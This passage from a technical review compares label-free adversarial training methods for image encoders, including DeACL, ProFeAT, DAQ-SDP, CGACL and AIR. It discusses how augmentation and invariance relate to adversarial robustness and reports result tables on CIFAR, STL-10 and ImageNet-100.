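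In an experiment without attacks, a student trained to directly match the teacher's representations reached 64.90% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with the teacher's 70.85%. With a trainable projection head, the student reached 73.14%, even though its representations had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 to the teacher's.

The augmentation change gives the teacher padded crops and the student padded crops with AutoAugment, which slightly hurt supervised networks in the DAJAT experiments. Addepalli and colleagues argue that label-free training needs varied images even more than supervised training, because its task is less closely related to classification. More varied images should also lead to more varied attacks. The teacher's mildly augmented images should give the student better targets and keep the task from becoming too hard.

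To test whether the attacks become more varied, they attacked a supervised TRADES network repeatedly, using a new augmentation of each image at every restart. The network's accuracy fell more over the restarts with strong augmentation than with mild augmentation. More varied attacks would produce this result, but it could also arise because strongly augmented images are harder to classify and each restart gives the network another chance to misclassify one.

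Comparing different pairs of views for the teacher and student gives more direct evidence. All runs use the ProFeAT loss with a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy is measured under GAMA, an attack that closely tracks AutoAttack. "Same" means the teacher and student receive the same augmented image, and "separate" means each gets its own random draw.

| Teacher's view | Student's view | GAMA | Standard accuracy |
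|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild, same | 25.29 | 56.57 |
| Mild | Mild, separate | 25.39 | 56.95 |
| Strong | Mild | 26.14 | 57.28 |
| Strong | Strong, same | 27.21 | 60.76 |
| Strong | Strong, separate | 28.15 | 59.51 |
| Mild | Strong (ProFeAT) | 27.41 | 61.05 |

Strong views clearly help the student, as every run that used them beat every run that didn't on both robust and standard accuracy. The teacher's view matters much less. Giving the teacher a mild view instead of the student's strong one added 0.20 points of robust accuracy and 0.29 points of standard accuracy, little more than the variation that Addepalli and colleagues found between repeated runs of ProFeAT.

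The fifth row fits poorly with the argument about difficulty. Two separately drawn strong views should be the hardest pair to match, yet this combination gave the highest robust accuracy in the table. Its standard accuracy was 1.5 points lower than ProFeAT's, so a mild view for the teacher may be a reasonable compromise, but robustness didn't require one.

A second ablation separates the augmentation from the projection head, again on CIFAR-100 with the larger network.

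| Training | GAMA | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeACL | 24.66 | 52.90 |
| DeACL with ProFeAT's augmentation | 27.13 | 52.83 |
| DeACL with ProFeAT's projection head | 25.04 | 57.66 |
| ProFeAT without its augmentation | 25.29 | 56.57 |
| ProFeAT | 27.41 | 61.05 |

The new augmentation improved only robustness when added to plain DeACL, while the projection head mostly improved standard accuracy. In the complete method, the augmentation raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points and standard accuracy by 4.5 points. The student seems to benefit more from varied images once it no longer has to copy the teacher exactly.

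The quality of the teacher had an even larger effect. When Addepalli and colleagues cut the teacher's training from 1,000 epochs to 100, its accuracy fell from 70.85% to 55.73%, and the student's robust accuracy fell from 27.41% to 20.86%. A better clean model therefore produced a more robust student, even though the clean model was not robust. Strong augmentation in the first stage probably helps robustness indirectly, by improving the teacher, since SimCLR learns poor features without it.

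### Four input streams

Zhang, Tang and Cao designed DAQ-SDP (2024) to address a different problem, the drop in robust accuracy between training and test images. They trained a ResNet-34 with DeACL, added a linear head, and measured its accuracy under PGD attack. On CIFAR-10 it classified 75.59% of attacked training images correctly but only 56.55% of attacked test images, a gap of 19 points. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 52.98% and 30.68%, a gap of 22 points. They suspected that the gap arose because the training images were too uniform and the model was too loosely constrained.

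To address the first problem, Zhang, Tang and Cao query the teacher with strongly augmented images as well as mildly augmented ones. A SimCLR teacher was trained on strongly augmented images, so its representations of them should be sensible, and the student can learn from those representations how to generalise. They argue that the student loses some of its ability to generalise during adversarial training if it sees the teacher's output only for mildly augmented images.

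They chose TrivialAugment over AutoAugment because the search that produced AutoAugment relied on labels. TrivialAugment needs no search, since it picks an operation and its strength at random for each image. ProFeAT uses AutoAugment, so it is not entirely label-free.

Each image then enters the student in four forms: mild and clean, mild and attacked, strong and clean, strong and attacked. Each of these streams has its own batch-normalization layers, while all other weights are shared. With a standing for the type of augmentation, the loss is

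$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{a \in \{\text{mild},\,\text{strong}\}} \Big[\cos\big(f_S^{a,\text{clean}}(x_a), f_T(x_a)\big) + \lambda \cos\big(f_S^{a,\text{adv}}(x_a + \delta_a), f_S^{a,\text{clean}}(x_a)\big)\Big]$$

The superscripts show which normalization layers the student uses, and λ is again 2. This is the DeACL loss applied once to the mild image and once to the strong one. Unlike in ProFeAT, the teacher receives the same strong image as the student. The teacher has only one set of normalization layers, so it can be any ordinary pretrained encoder. After training, the student keeps only the normalization layers for mild, attacked images, much as DAJAT keeps only its layers for simple augmentation.

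The method addresses the second problem separately from augmentation. Late in training, after epoch 60, it also nudges the student's weights in the direction that raises the loss before computing each update. This favours weights that still work well when they change slightly.

With a ResNet-34, the complete method improved on DeACL on both datasets.

| Dataset | Method | AutoAttack | PGD | Standard accuracy |
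|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DeACL | 47.99 | 56.86 | 82.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAQ-SDP | 49.22 | 58.57 | 84.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeACL | 21.31 | 30.68 | 51.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAQ-SDP | 23.42 | 33.09 | 53.54 |

The accuracy gap between training and test images narrowed to 17 points on CIFAR-10 and to slightly under 18 on CIFAR-100. But about half of the CIFAR-100 reduction came from lower accuracy on the training images, which is not a benefit in itself.

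Zhang, Tang and Cao separated the two remedies on CIFAR-100, where they measured robustness under PGD.

| Training | PGD | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeACL | 30.68 | 51.44 |
| Strong augmentation, one set of normalization layers | 31.56 | 52.27 |
| Strong augmentation, separate layers | 32.11 | 52.67 |
| Weight perturbation only | 32.37 | 51.56 |
| Both (DAQ-SDP) | 33.09 | 53.54 |

Strong augmentation with separate layers added 1.43 points of robust accuracy and 1.23 points of standard accuracy. Weight perturbation added slightly more robust accuracy (1.69 points) and almost no standard accuracy. The two robustness gains overlap, since adding the augmentation to a run with weight perturbation raised robust accuracy by only 0.72 points. It still raised standard accuracy by 2 points, so in the complete method it mainly helps on clean images.

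The second row is the most surprising because strong augmentation helped even with shared normalization layers, and separating them added just half a point. In supervised training, DAJAT's ResNet-18 lost 8 points of robust accuracy when strongly augmented images shared normalization layers with the others. ProFeAT also gained from AutoAugment without separate layers for strongly augmented images. A clean teacher may make strong augmentation easier to tolerate because it gives each altered image its own target, while a label stays the same even when little of the object remains visible. These experiments used different networks and datasets, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

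### Does this overturn the earlier results?

Zhang, Tang and Cao present their results as a challenge to the view, which they attribute to DeACL and DynACL, that complex augmentation harms label-free robustness. The DeACL evidence looked very convincing because strong augmentation had removed most of the student's robustness.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different augmentations. DeACL's strong set included the small, enlarged crops used in contrastive learning. AutoAugment and TrivialAugment rotate, shear or recolour a picture, but they don't cut out a tenth of it and enlarge that to fill the frame. The results are compatible if the small crops cause most of the harm.

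The student's task also differed. In two of DeACL's three tests, the clean and attacked images were augmented differently, so the student had to match an attacked view with a clean view that might show another part of the picture. ProFeAT and DAQ-SDP always match an attacked view with its own unattacked copy. This fairer test, which was missing from the 3SAT experiments, suggests that attacking augmented images is not harmful in itself.

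This reading could change depending on which crops DAQ-SDP used for mild augmentation. Zhang, Tang and Cao describe that augmentation as random resized crops and flips, and resized crops are normally the kind used in contrastive learning. If they meant this literally, all their streams contained such crops, and the challenge to earlier work would be stronger. But they describe DeACL's second stage in the same words, and DeACL's developers specify padded crops for it, so they may have used the phrase loosely.

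### Network capacity

On a ResNet-18, DAQ-SDP was no better than DeACL under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 (45.12% against 45.31%). On a ResNet-50, it beat DeACL by 1.25 points (49.49% against 48.24%), about the same gain as on a ResNet-34. Zhang, Tang and Cao attribute the lack of improvement on the ResNet-18 to its limited capacity. As evidence, they report that adding one strongly augmented view lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training images from 54.45% to 52.78%.

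A small network plausibly has less capacity for this. Adversarial training with labels already strains that capacity. Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that some small networks learned nothing useful when trained against PGD, while wider ones trained successfully. But lower training accuracy is weak evidence of limited capacity, because any method that reduces overfitting can cause it. On CIFAR-100, the complete method also lowered a ResNet-34's clean accuracy on the training images, from 60.27% to 59.34%, but improved its test accuracy.

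The other ResNet-18 scores don't look like those of an overloaded network either. Standard accuracy rose from 80.17% to 81.76%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 53.95% to 55.15%. Only accuracy under AutoAttack, the stricter attack, showed no gain. The CIFAR-100 ablation uses PGD alone, so its 1.43-point gain from strong augmentation might also shrink under AutoAttack.

ProFeAT provides better evidence that model size matters. Addepalli and colleagues used several methods to train a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10, which has four times as many parameters. The figures are accuracy under AutoAttack, with a linear head trained on clean images.

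| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, with labels | 47.60 | 51.59 | 23.14 | 25.72 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 | 45.50 | 20.05 | 20.58 |
| DeACL | 48.15 | 48.85 | 21.91 | 23.82 |
| ProFeAT | 47.02 | 51.95 | 22.61 | 26.81 |

The larger network adds 4 to 5 points to ProFeAT's scores but at most 2 to DeACL's, and it makes DynACL++ slightly worse on CIFAR-10. With the small network, ProFeAT is actually 1.1 points less robust than DeACL on CIFAR-10. With the large one, it is 3 points ahead on both datasets and slightly ahead of TRADES. (That TRADES baseline is not the strongest available. With weight averaging, the same network reached 56.17% on CIFAR-10 in the DAJAT experiments.)

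Addepalli and colleagues offer two reasons why ProFeAT scales better. A larger student can copy the teacher's quirks more closely, which gives the projection head more to correct, and it also needs more varied data, which the strong augmentation provides. Their ablation fits the second reason, because the augmentation supplied most of the extra robustness on the large network. The same ablation on a ResNet-18 would be needed to show whether augmentation is also what limits ProFeAT there.

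However, parameter count is only a rough guide to capacity. On CIFAR-100, a ViT-B/16 vision transformer with 86 million parameters scored 17.49% with DeACL and 21.52% with ProFeAT, even though its teacher had trained on ImageNet. Both scores are below those of a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters.

The DeACL row also shows that the baseline result varies between papers. The DeACL paper reported 45.31% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but Addepalli and colleagues reached 48.15% with the same method and their own, better-tuned teacher. They also chose the learning rate for the linear head more carefully, which may account for some of the difference. This 2.8-point difference is larger than any AutoAttack gain that DAQ-SDP reports over DeACL, and DAQ-SDP's ResNet-18 comparison uses the lower figure.

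### Mild augmentation and a better attack

*Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) improved the second stage without adding strong augmentation to it. Its method, CGACL, begins with the full SimCLR set, including crops that keep as little as 8% of the image, colour jitter, greyscale and blur. The second stage uses only padded crops and flips, except on ImageNet-100, where it resizes each photo, crops the centre and sometimes flips it.

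CGACL changes the attack. An attack that maximises the contrastive loss pushes an image towards whichever other images are in the batch, and Seo and colleagues point out that some of these may be very similar to it. Moving a cat towards another cat teaches the encoder little, so CGACL clusters the student's representations at the start of every epoch. The attacker then pushes each image away from the centre of its own cluster and towards the centre of a distant one.

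This works only if the clusters roughly follow the classes, and the clean stage makes that possible. When Seo and colleagues clustered SimCLR representations, the most common class made up 81% of a cluster on average for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100. Strong augmentation in the first stage thus helps produce both good targets and good attacks for the second.

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with a linear head trained on clean images, as Seo and colleagues report it.

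| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynACL++ | 47.05 | 19.71 | 47.80 | 19.42 |
| DeACL | 45.31 | 20.34 | 58.50 | 17.40 |
| CGACL | 50.09 | 23.12 | 66.09 | 23.90 |

CGACL's standard accuracy was 83.19%, 51.56%, 84.68% and 56.66% on the four datasets. Its CIFAR-10 score is about level with 3SAT's 49.73%, but CGACL is 5 points behind 3SAT on CIFAR-100 and 18 points ahead on STL-10. DeACL also does very well on STL-10, which suggests that training a clean model first is especially useful when there are many unlabelled images.

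Seo and colleagues took DeACL's two CIFAR scores from the original publication. CGACL's lead on CIFAR-10 falls from 4.8 points to 1.9 when measured against the 48.15% that Addepalli and colleagues obtained. The ResNet-34 results, which are also AutoAttack scores, are more useful because Seo and colleagues trained that baseline themselves and DAQ-SDP did well on the same network.

| Method, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
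|---|---|---|
| DeACL, trained by Zhang, Tang and Cao | 47.99 | 21.31 |
| DeACL, trained by Seo and colleagues | 49.60 | 22.89 |
| DAQ-SDP | 49.22 | 23.42 |
| CGACL | 51.90 | 24.75 |

When Seo and colleagues ran plain DeACL with mild augmentation, it slightly outperformed DAQ-SDP on CIFAR-10 and came within half a point of it on CIFAR-100. DAQ-SDP's improvement over its own baseline is still real, since both results came from the same group. But it is about as large as the difference between two groups' runs of DeACL, so better tuning might help as much as strong augmentation on a network of this size.

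CGACL beats DAQ-SDP by 1.3 to 2.7 points and the better DeACL runs by about 2. The new attack may not account for all of this gain, because CGACL also gives the robustness term a weight of 6 where DeACL uses 2, keeps separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images, and trains the student for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, twice as long as DeACL. CGACL is fairly insensitive to which distant cluster the attack targets. Across six settings of the minimum distance, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 stayed between 49.16% and 50.59%.

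The extra training time is modest. On one RTX 2080 Ti, CGACL took 12.9 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.3 for DeACL and 52.5 for DynACL. On ImageNet-100, however, CGACL took 216 hours, only slightly less than DynACL's 241, because the clean stage alone took 191.

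## Is learning invariance at odds with learning robustness?

Invariance and robustness are compatible in principle. A classifier can ignore both crops and small attacks as long as the two combined never make images of different classes look alike. In practice, networks often become less robust when they must also handle large rotations or shifts, but much of the evidence points to limited capacity or imperfect training as the cause. In some experiments, extra invariance made networks slightly more robust. Contrastive learning without attacks during training gives no useful protection at the usual perturbation budget, and results under weaker attacks conflict on whether it is more fragile than supervised learning.

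### Why both are possible

A classifier f is invariant to a set of transformations if f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x and every transformation T in the set. It is robust at x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε. Both require the prediction to stay the same when the input changes, but the changes are very different.

Crops tend to change an image much more than adversarial attacks do, but in fewer ways. Even a one-pixel sideways shift changes every pixel value by 255 if the image consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, while an attack with the usual budget changes each value by at most 8. However, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image separately within that budget, whereas a few numbers for position, size and shape describe any crop.

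One classifier can be both invariant and robust if transformed views of different classes always differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel value. By the earlier argument about separated classes, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest view is then right even under attack. Any conflict must therefore come from views of different classes that are too close together, a network too small to represent such a classifier, too little data to learn it, or training that fails to find it.

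Exact invariance could even make robustness easier to transfer. When software enlarges a crop, it normally computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, so T(x + δ) = Tx + Tδ, and Tδ is also within the budget. If f is robust on crops and invariant on every input, including attacked images, then

$$f(x+\delta) = f(Tx + T\delta) = f(Tx) = f(x)$$

If an encoder were perfectly invariant to cropping, robustness learned on crops would carry over to whole images despite the distribution gap between them. Real encoders are only roughly invariant, especially on attacked images, so their robustness may not carry over.

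### Rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), argue that there is a real trade-off. They prove it for an artificial dataset with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The first coordinate of each input equals y with probability p. Each of the other d coordinates is random noise with a slight lean towards the class:

$$x_t \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{2 c_t y}{\sqrt{d}},\, 1\right)$$

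The c's are a fixed pattern of 1s and −1s. A transformation moves these d coordinates round in a circle, much as a quarter turn moves the pixels of an image. Each coordinate is almost useless alone, but a classifier that uses the pattern to combine them all can be correct about 98% of the time.

According to the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 4/√d. That is enough to reverse the lean of every weak coordinate, so only the first coordinate remains reliable. If A_shift is the accuracy on randomly shifted inputs and A_adv is the accuracy under attack, then

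$$A_{\text{adv}} \le 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\, A_{\text{shift}}$$

With p = 0.7, a classifier that scores 97% on shifted inputs can score at most 58% under attack, while one that uses only the first coordinate scores 70% in both cases.

The theorem is about accuracy, since a classifier that gave every input the same label would be perfectly invariant and robust but right only half the time. The attack also makes the weak coordinates of one class look like those of the other, so the separation condition fails. Even without shifts, this attack would force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Kamath and colleagues derive their proof from an earlier result of that kind.

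Their experiments are closer to practice. They trained VGG16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with labels, randomly rotating the images by up to 180 degrees in either direction. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD, on unaltered images and on randomly rotated images.

| Training | PGD | Standard accuracy | Rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations, no attacks | 0.00 | 85.00 | 83.78 |
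| Attacks, no rotations | 44.88 | 80.08 | 33.07 |
| Attacks and rotations | 32.79 | 54.60 | 53.69 |
| Attacks and rotations, both growing | 36.01 | 64.96 | 61.41 |
| Rotations alone, then both growing | 37.16 | 66.58 | 63.04 |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 12 points, but it lowered standard accuracy by 25. Dividing one by the other, about 56% of correctly classified images survived the attack without rotations and 60% with them. The network lost robust accuracy because it classified fewer images correctly in the first place, which suggests that the combined task was too hard for it. (The images it still got right may also have been the easier ones.)

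The last two rows use a schedule that Kamath and colleagues call CuSP. Each time the learning rate falls, CuSP increases the rotation range (from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees) and the perturbation budget (from 2 to 4 to 8 on the 0–255 scale). With the same network and dataset, CuSP scored higher on all three measures than training at full difficulty throughout, so at least part of the conflict is a failure of optimization. The best CuSP run in the table is still 7.7 points less robust than training without rotations, and these experiments don't show whether a larger network could close that gap.

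CuSP goes from mild to strong augmentation, whereas DynACL goes from strong to mild. This may be because the two methods were tested differently. Kamath and colleagues wanted a network that could handle rotated images, so it made sense to finish training with the widest range of rotations. Luo and colleagues tested only on ordinary images.

Training for rotation invariance and adversarial robustness one after the other worked badly. A network trained first on rotated images and then on unrotated adversarial examples reached 45.80% accuracy under PGD, but only 33.19% on rotated images. In the opposite order, robust accuracy fell to zero. Kamath and colleagues describe this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. DynACL faces a similar risk when it weakens its augmentation, although it trains on adversarial examples throughout.

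### Shifts

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two images. One has a white dot on a grey background and the other has a black dot. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the straight-line distance between the images is 2, so a linear classifier can separate them with a margin of 2.

If a linear classifier must also give the same answer wherever the dot is, with dots that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite edge, it can use only the average brightness of the image. With d pixels, the margin then shrinks to 2/√d, which is 0.0625 for a 32×32 greyscale image. An attacker can cancel the white dot's effect by darkening every pixel by 1/1,024, a change nobody would notice.

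But a better invariant classifier for this example could find the pixel furthest from grey and check whether it is lighter or darker. This rule works wherever the dot is, and it withstands any change of less than 0.5 per pixel. The weakness therefore comes from what the network learns, not from shift invariance itself. Singla and colleagues prove that a two-layer convolutional network with infinitely many channels learns the fragile linear rule, under standard assumptions about such networks. Real networks trained on the two images had the same weakness.

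They also tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by training several versions of one convolutional network that differed only in how much padding they added around the image. A random shift left the network's answer unchanged 18% of the time with no padding and 98% of the time with the most padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AlexNet was less shift-invariant than newer networks such as ResNets, and it lost accuracy more slowly as attacks became stronger. This comparison is weaker evidence because the networks differ in many other ways. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet was also less accurate on clean images.

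One of their own experiments shows that shift invariance can help. The researchers made two artificial datasets and measured the average distance an attacker had to move an input to change the model's answer, so a larger distance means more robustness. These are the results with 50 examples per class.

| Data | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
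| Waves of different frequencies | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a random pattern produces patterns that point in many new directions, so a class spreads out and comes closer to the other class. Shifting a wave gives a mixture of the sine and cosine waves of the same frequency. Both were already in the class, so invariance to shifts adds nothing new to it, and in this case the invariant network was twice as robust. Crops of photographs seem more like the random patterns, since a crop of a wheel looks quite different from the whole car.

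Building symmetry into a network can also improve robustness. An equivariant network is one whose internal features rotate or shift along with the image. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that rotation-equivariant networks were much less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is not very surprising, because these networks are built to handle such changes. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that combining rotation- and scale-equivariant layers improved accuracy under adversarial attack, without adversarial training. However, Kamath and colleagues found that rotation-equivariant networks became less robust as they were trained on a wider range of rotations. An equivariant design and training on wider rotations may therefore have opposite effects on robustness.

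### Robustness that goes too far

A network can also ignore too much. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied images that someone has changed so that people give them a new label while the network keeps its old answer. For an image x with true label O(x), they define the smallest change that alters its class as

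$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x + \Delta) \text{ is a different class}\}$$

If a network is robust to changes larger than ε*, it must misclassify some image whose true class has changed. A smaller perturbation budget avoids this problem, but the network can still fail on larger changes that don't affect the class, such as a slight shift of the image. No single budget prevents both errors, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look to people.

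Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and researchers commonly use budgets of 0.3 or 0.4. They altered test digits to look like other digits while staying within the budget, then asked 40 people to label them. With a budget of 0.4, their automatic method changed people's answer for 37% of digits, and careful editing by hand changed it for 88%.

One network was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate for any change of up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The guarantee was correct under the assumption that the altered digits kept their original labels.

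Data augmentation reduced the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained against attacks agreed with people more often when the training digits were also slightly rotated and shifted. Augmentation also made it harder to train networks to be robust at large attack budgets, which is desirable when such robustness means ignoring real differences between digits. Even with augmentation, networks trained for large budgets agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

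For whole CIFAR-10 images, the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 looks much safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times as large, reliably misled people. But 8/255 could be too large for small crops, some of which are nearly blank and look alike whatever their class.

### A penalty for inconsistent responses

If invariance itself harmed robustness, training an encoder to be more invariant should make it less robust. Xu and colleagues' adversarial invariant regularization (AIR) tests this by encouraging more invariance without changing the augmentation.

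AIR is based on a causal model in which content and style are independent causes of an image, and only content determines its label. In a photo of a car, the car is content, and the colour cast and framing are style. Augmentation changes style but not content, so the encoder should respond to an attack in the same way whichever augmentation was applied beforehand.

For an image x, let x_u be a view made with augmentation u, and let x_u + δ_u be that view after an attack. AIR computes two quantities:

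$$q_u(x) \propto \exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x), f(x_u+\delta_u))/\tau\big), \qquad r_u(x) \propto \exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_u+\delta_u), f(x_u))/\tau\big)$$

Here f includes the projection head. The first quantity is large if the attacked view stays close to the original image, and the second is large if it stays close to its own unattacked view. Each is scaled to add up to 1 over the batch, so what counts is how an image compares with the others. For two augmentations i and j, the penalty is

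$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AIR}} = \sum_x q_i(x)\, r_i(x) \log \frac{q_i(x)\, r_i(x)}{q_j(x)\, r_j(x)}$$

The penalty is zero when both augmentations give the same products. Xu and colleagues add it to the contrastive loss, along with a second copy that uses no attack, each with a weight of 0.5. The next table compares results with and without the penalties, using a ResNet-18 and a linear head trained on clean images. AA is accuracy under AutoAttack and SA is standard accuracy.

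| Method | Dataset | AA without | AA with | SA without | SA with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | CIFAR-10 | 37.39 | 38.89 | 78.27 | 80.03 |
| ACL | CIFAR-100 | 15.78 | 16.14 | 45.70 | 49.75 |
| ACL | STL-10 | 35.80 | 36.94 | 67.90 | 68.91 |
| DynACL | CIFAR-10 | 45.05 | 45.17 | 75.39 | 78.08 |
| DynACL | CIFAR-100 | 19.31 | 20.45 | 45.67 | 46.84 |
| DynACL | STL-10 | 46.49 | 47.66 | 69.59 | 72.30 |

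Both measures rose in all six comparisons. The robustness gains are small, and the 0.12 points for DynACL on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance, but there is no sign of harm. The ACL rows are the cleaner test because Xu and colleagues also dropped two other components from DynACL. The penalties also improved transfer from CIFAR-10 pretraining to CIFAR-100 testing, raising ACL's standard accuracy from 32.61% to 39.45% and its robust accuracy from 9.98% to 11.04%.

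The causal picture doesn't fit strong crops well. A crop that leaves out the car changes the content, not just the style. The penalty then trains the encoder to respond the same way to two different things. This might be one reason the penalty helps robustness so little.

Supervised training provides similar evidence. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) penalised networks for changing their predictions under the most damaging spatial transformation. On CIFAR-10, this cut the error on images transformed this way by a fifth for the same computation. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, robust training also improved accuracy on ordinary test images. This shows that invariance need not reduce accuracy, but it is only weak evidence about pixel attacks, because these attacks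 moved the image instead of slightly altering its pixels.

### Contrastive learning without attacks

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to ignore large changes to an image, but this doesn't make it ignore small adversarial changes at the usual budget of 8/255. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) measured 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget for both supervised and contrastive networks on CIFAR-10. Researchers have to use weaker attacks to find any difference between the two.

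Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 epochs using three methods, then attacked them with a budget of only 1/255. One method, supervised contrastive learning, uses a contrastive loss but treats all images of a class as positives for one another.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy loss | 95.4 | 18.6 | 74.9 | 13.6 |
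| Labels, contrastive loss | 95.5 | 24.3 | 76.3 | 11.9 |
| No labels, contrastive loss | 92.7 | 13.7 | 68.9 | 8.7 |

The label-free network was the least robust on both datasets. Augmentation can't explain why it was less robust than the supervised contrastive network, because both used the same augmentation. (The cross-entropy network used weaker colour jitter.) Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to false negatives, which are images of the same class that the loss pushes apart. They argue that this spreads each class out and brings different classes closer together, so an attack can cause a misclassification with a smaller change. On CIFAR-10, two images of different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as two images of the same class after supervised contrastive learning, but only 1.19 times after label-free training.

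One test of this explanation stopped the loss from pushing apart images whose representations were already very similar. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 13.7% to 19.3% on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training, the same change raised ACL's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 39.8% to 41.3%. This agrees with the DeACL experiments, in which a loss term that pushed images apart made the student much less robust.

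Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared seven published label-free ResNet-50 networks with a supervised one on ImageNet and found the label-free networks generally more robust. The "all attacks" column below averages over both attacks tailored to each image and universal perturbations, where the same pattern is added to every image. FGSM is an attack that takes one gradient step.

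| Network | Clean | All attacks | Relative loss | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo V3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 46% | 42.7 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 48% | 39.4 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 48% | 42.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 49% | 42.4 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 55% | 38.8 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 55% | 24.7 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 57% | 24.7 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 53% | 24.3 |

These results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Under attack, four of the networks trained without labels did better than the supervised one and three did worse. SimCLR looks better than the supervised network only when measured by relative loss of accuracy, which favours a network that was less accurate before the attack.

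The two studies also agree where they overlap. Gupta and colleagues attacked published ImageNet networks with FGSM at 0.25/255 and measured 24.33% for SimCLR, 39.40% for BYOL and 38.20% for the supervised network, all within a percentage point of the figures in the table. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Çağatan and colleagues found that the supervised network was the most robust under FGSM with a frozen encoder, as Gupta and colleagues would expect.

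Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of networks and attacks. Gupta and colleagues tested MoCo V3 and DINO only as vision transformers, and MoCo V3, which uses a contrastive loss, did worse than DINO, which doesn't. With a ResNet-50, MoCo V3 does better. Çağatan and colleagues found that the transformer design helps DINO but hurts MoCo V3. Published networks also differ in training length and augmentation. Gupta and colleagues matched both in their CIFAR experiments, so those results are better evidence about the contrastive loss, but only for small images.

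The explanation based on class distances remains doubtful. Çağatan and colleagues measured distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found no useful relationship with robustness. Removing false negatives clearly helped in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, but perhaps not because it made classes tighter.

Çağatan and colleagues also compared versions of BYOL with different augmentation, still without adversarial training. The figures are the share of clean accuracy each version lost.

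| BYOL version | Attacks made for each image | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Full augmentation | 56% | 39% |
| Full augmentation, batch size 512 | 56% | 43% |
| Full augmentation, batch size 128 | 57% | 41% |
| No colour distortion | 60% | 46% |
| Crops and colour distortion only | 60% | 48% |

Versions with less augmentation were slightly less robust, especially to universal perturbations, though Çağatan and colleagues call for more controlled experiments. Luo and colleagues found the opposite for ACL, where weaker augmentation improved robustness. So the invariance that strong augmentation teaches does not seem to harm robustness by itself, and the harm may appear only when training also includes attacks.
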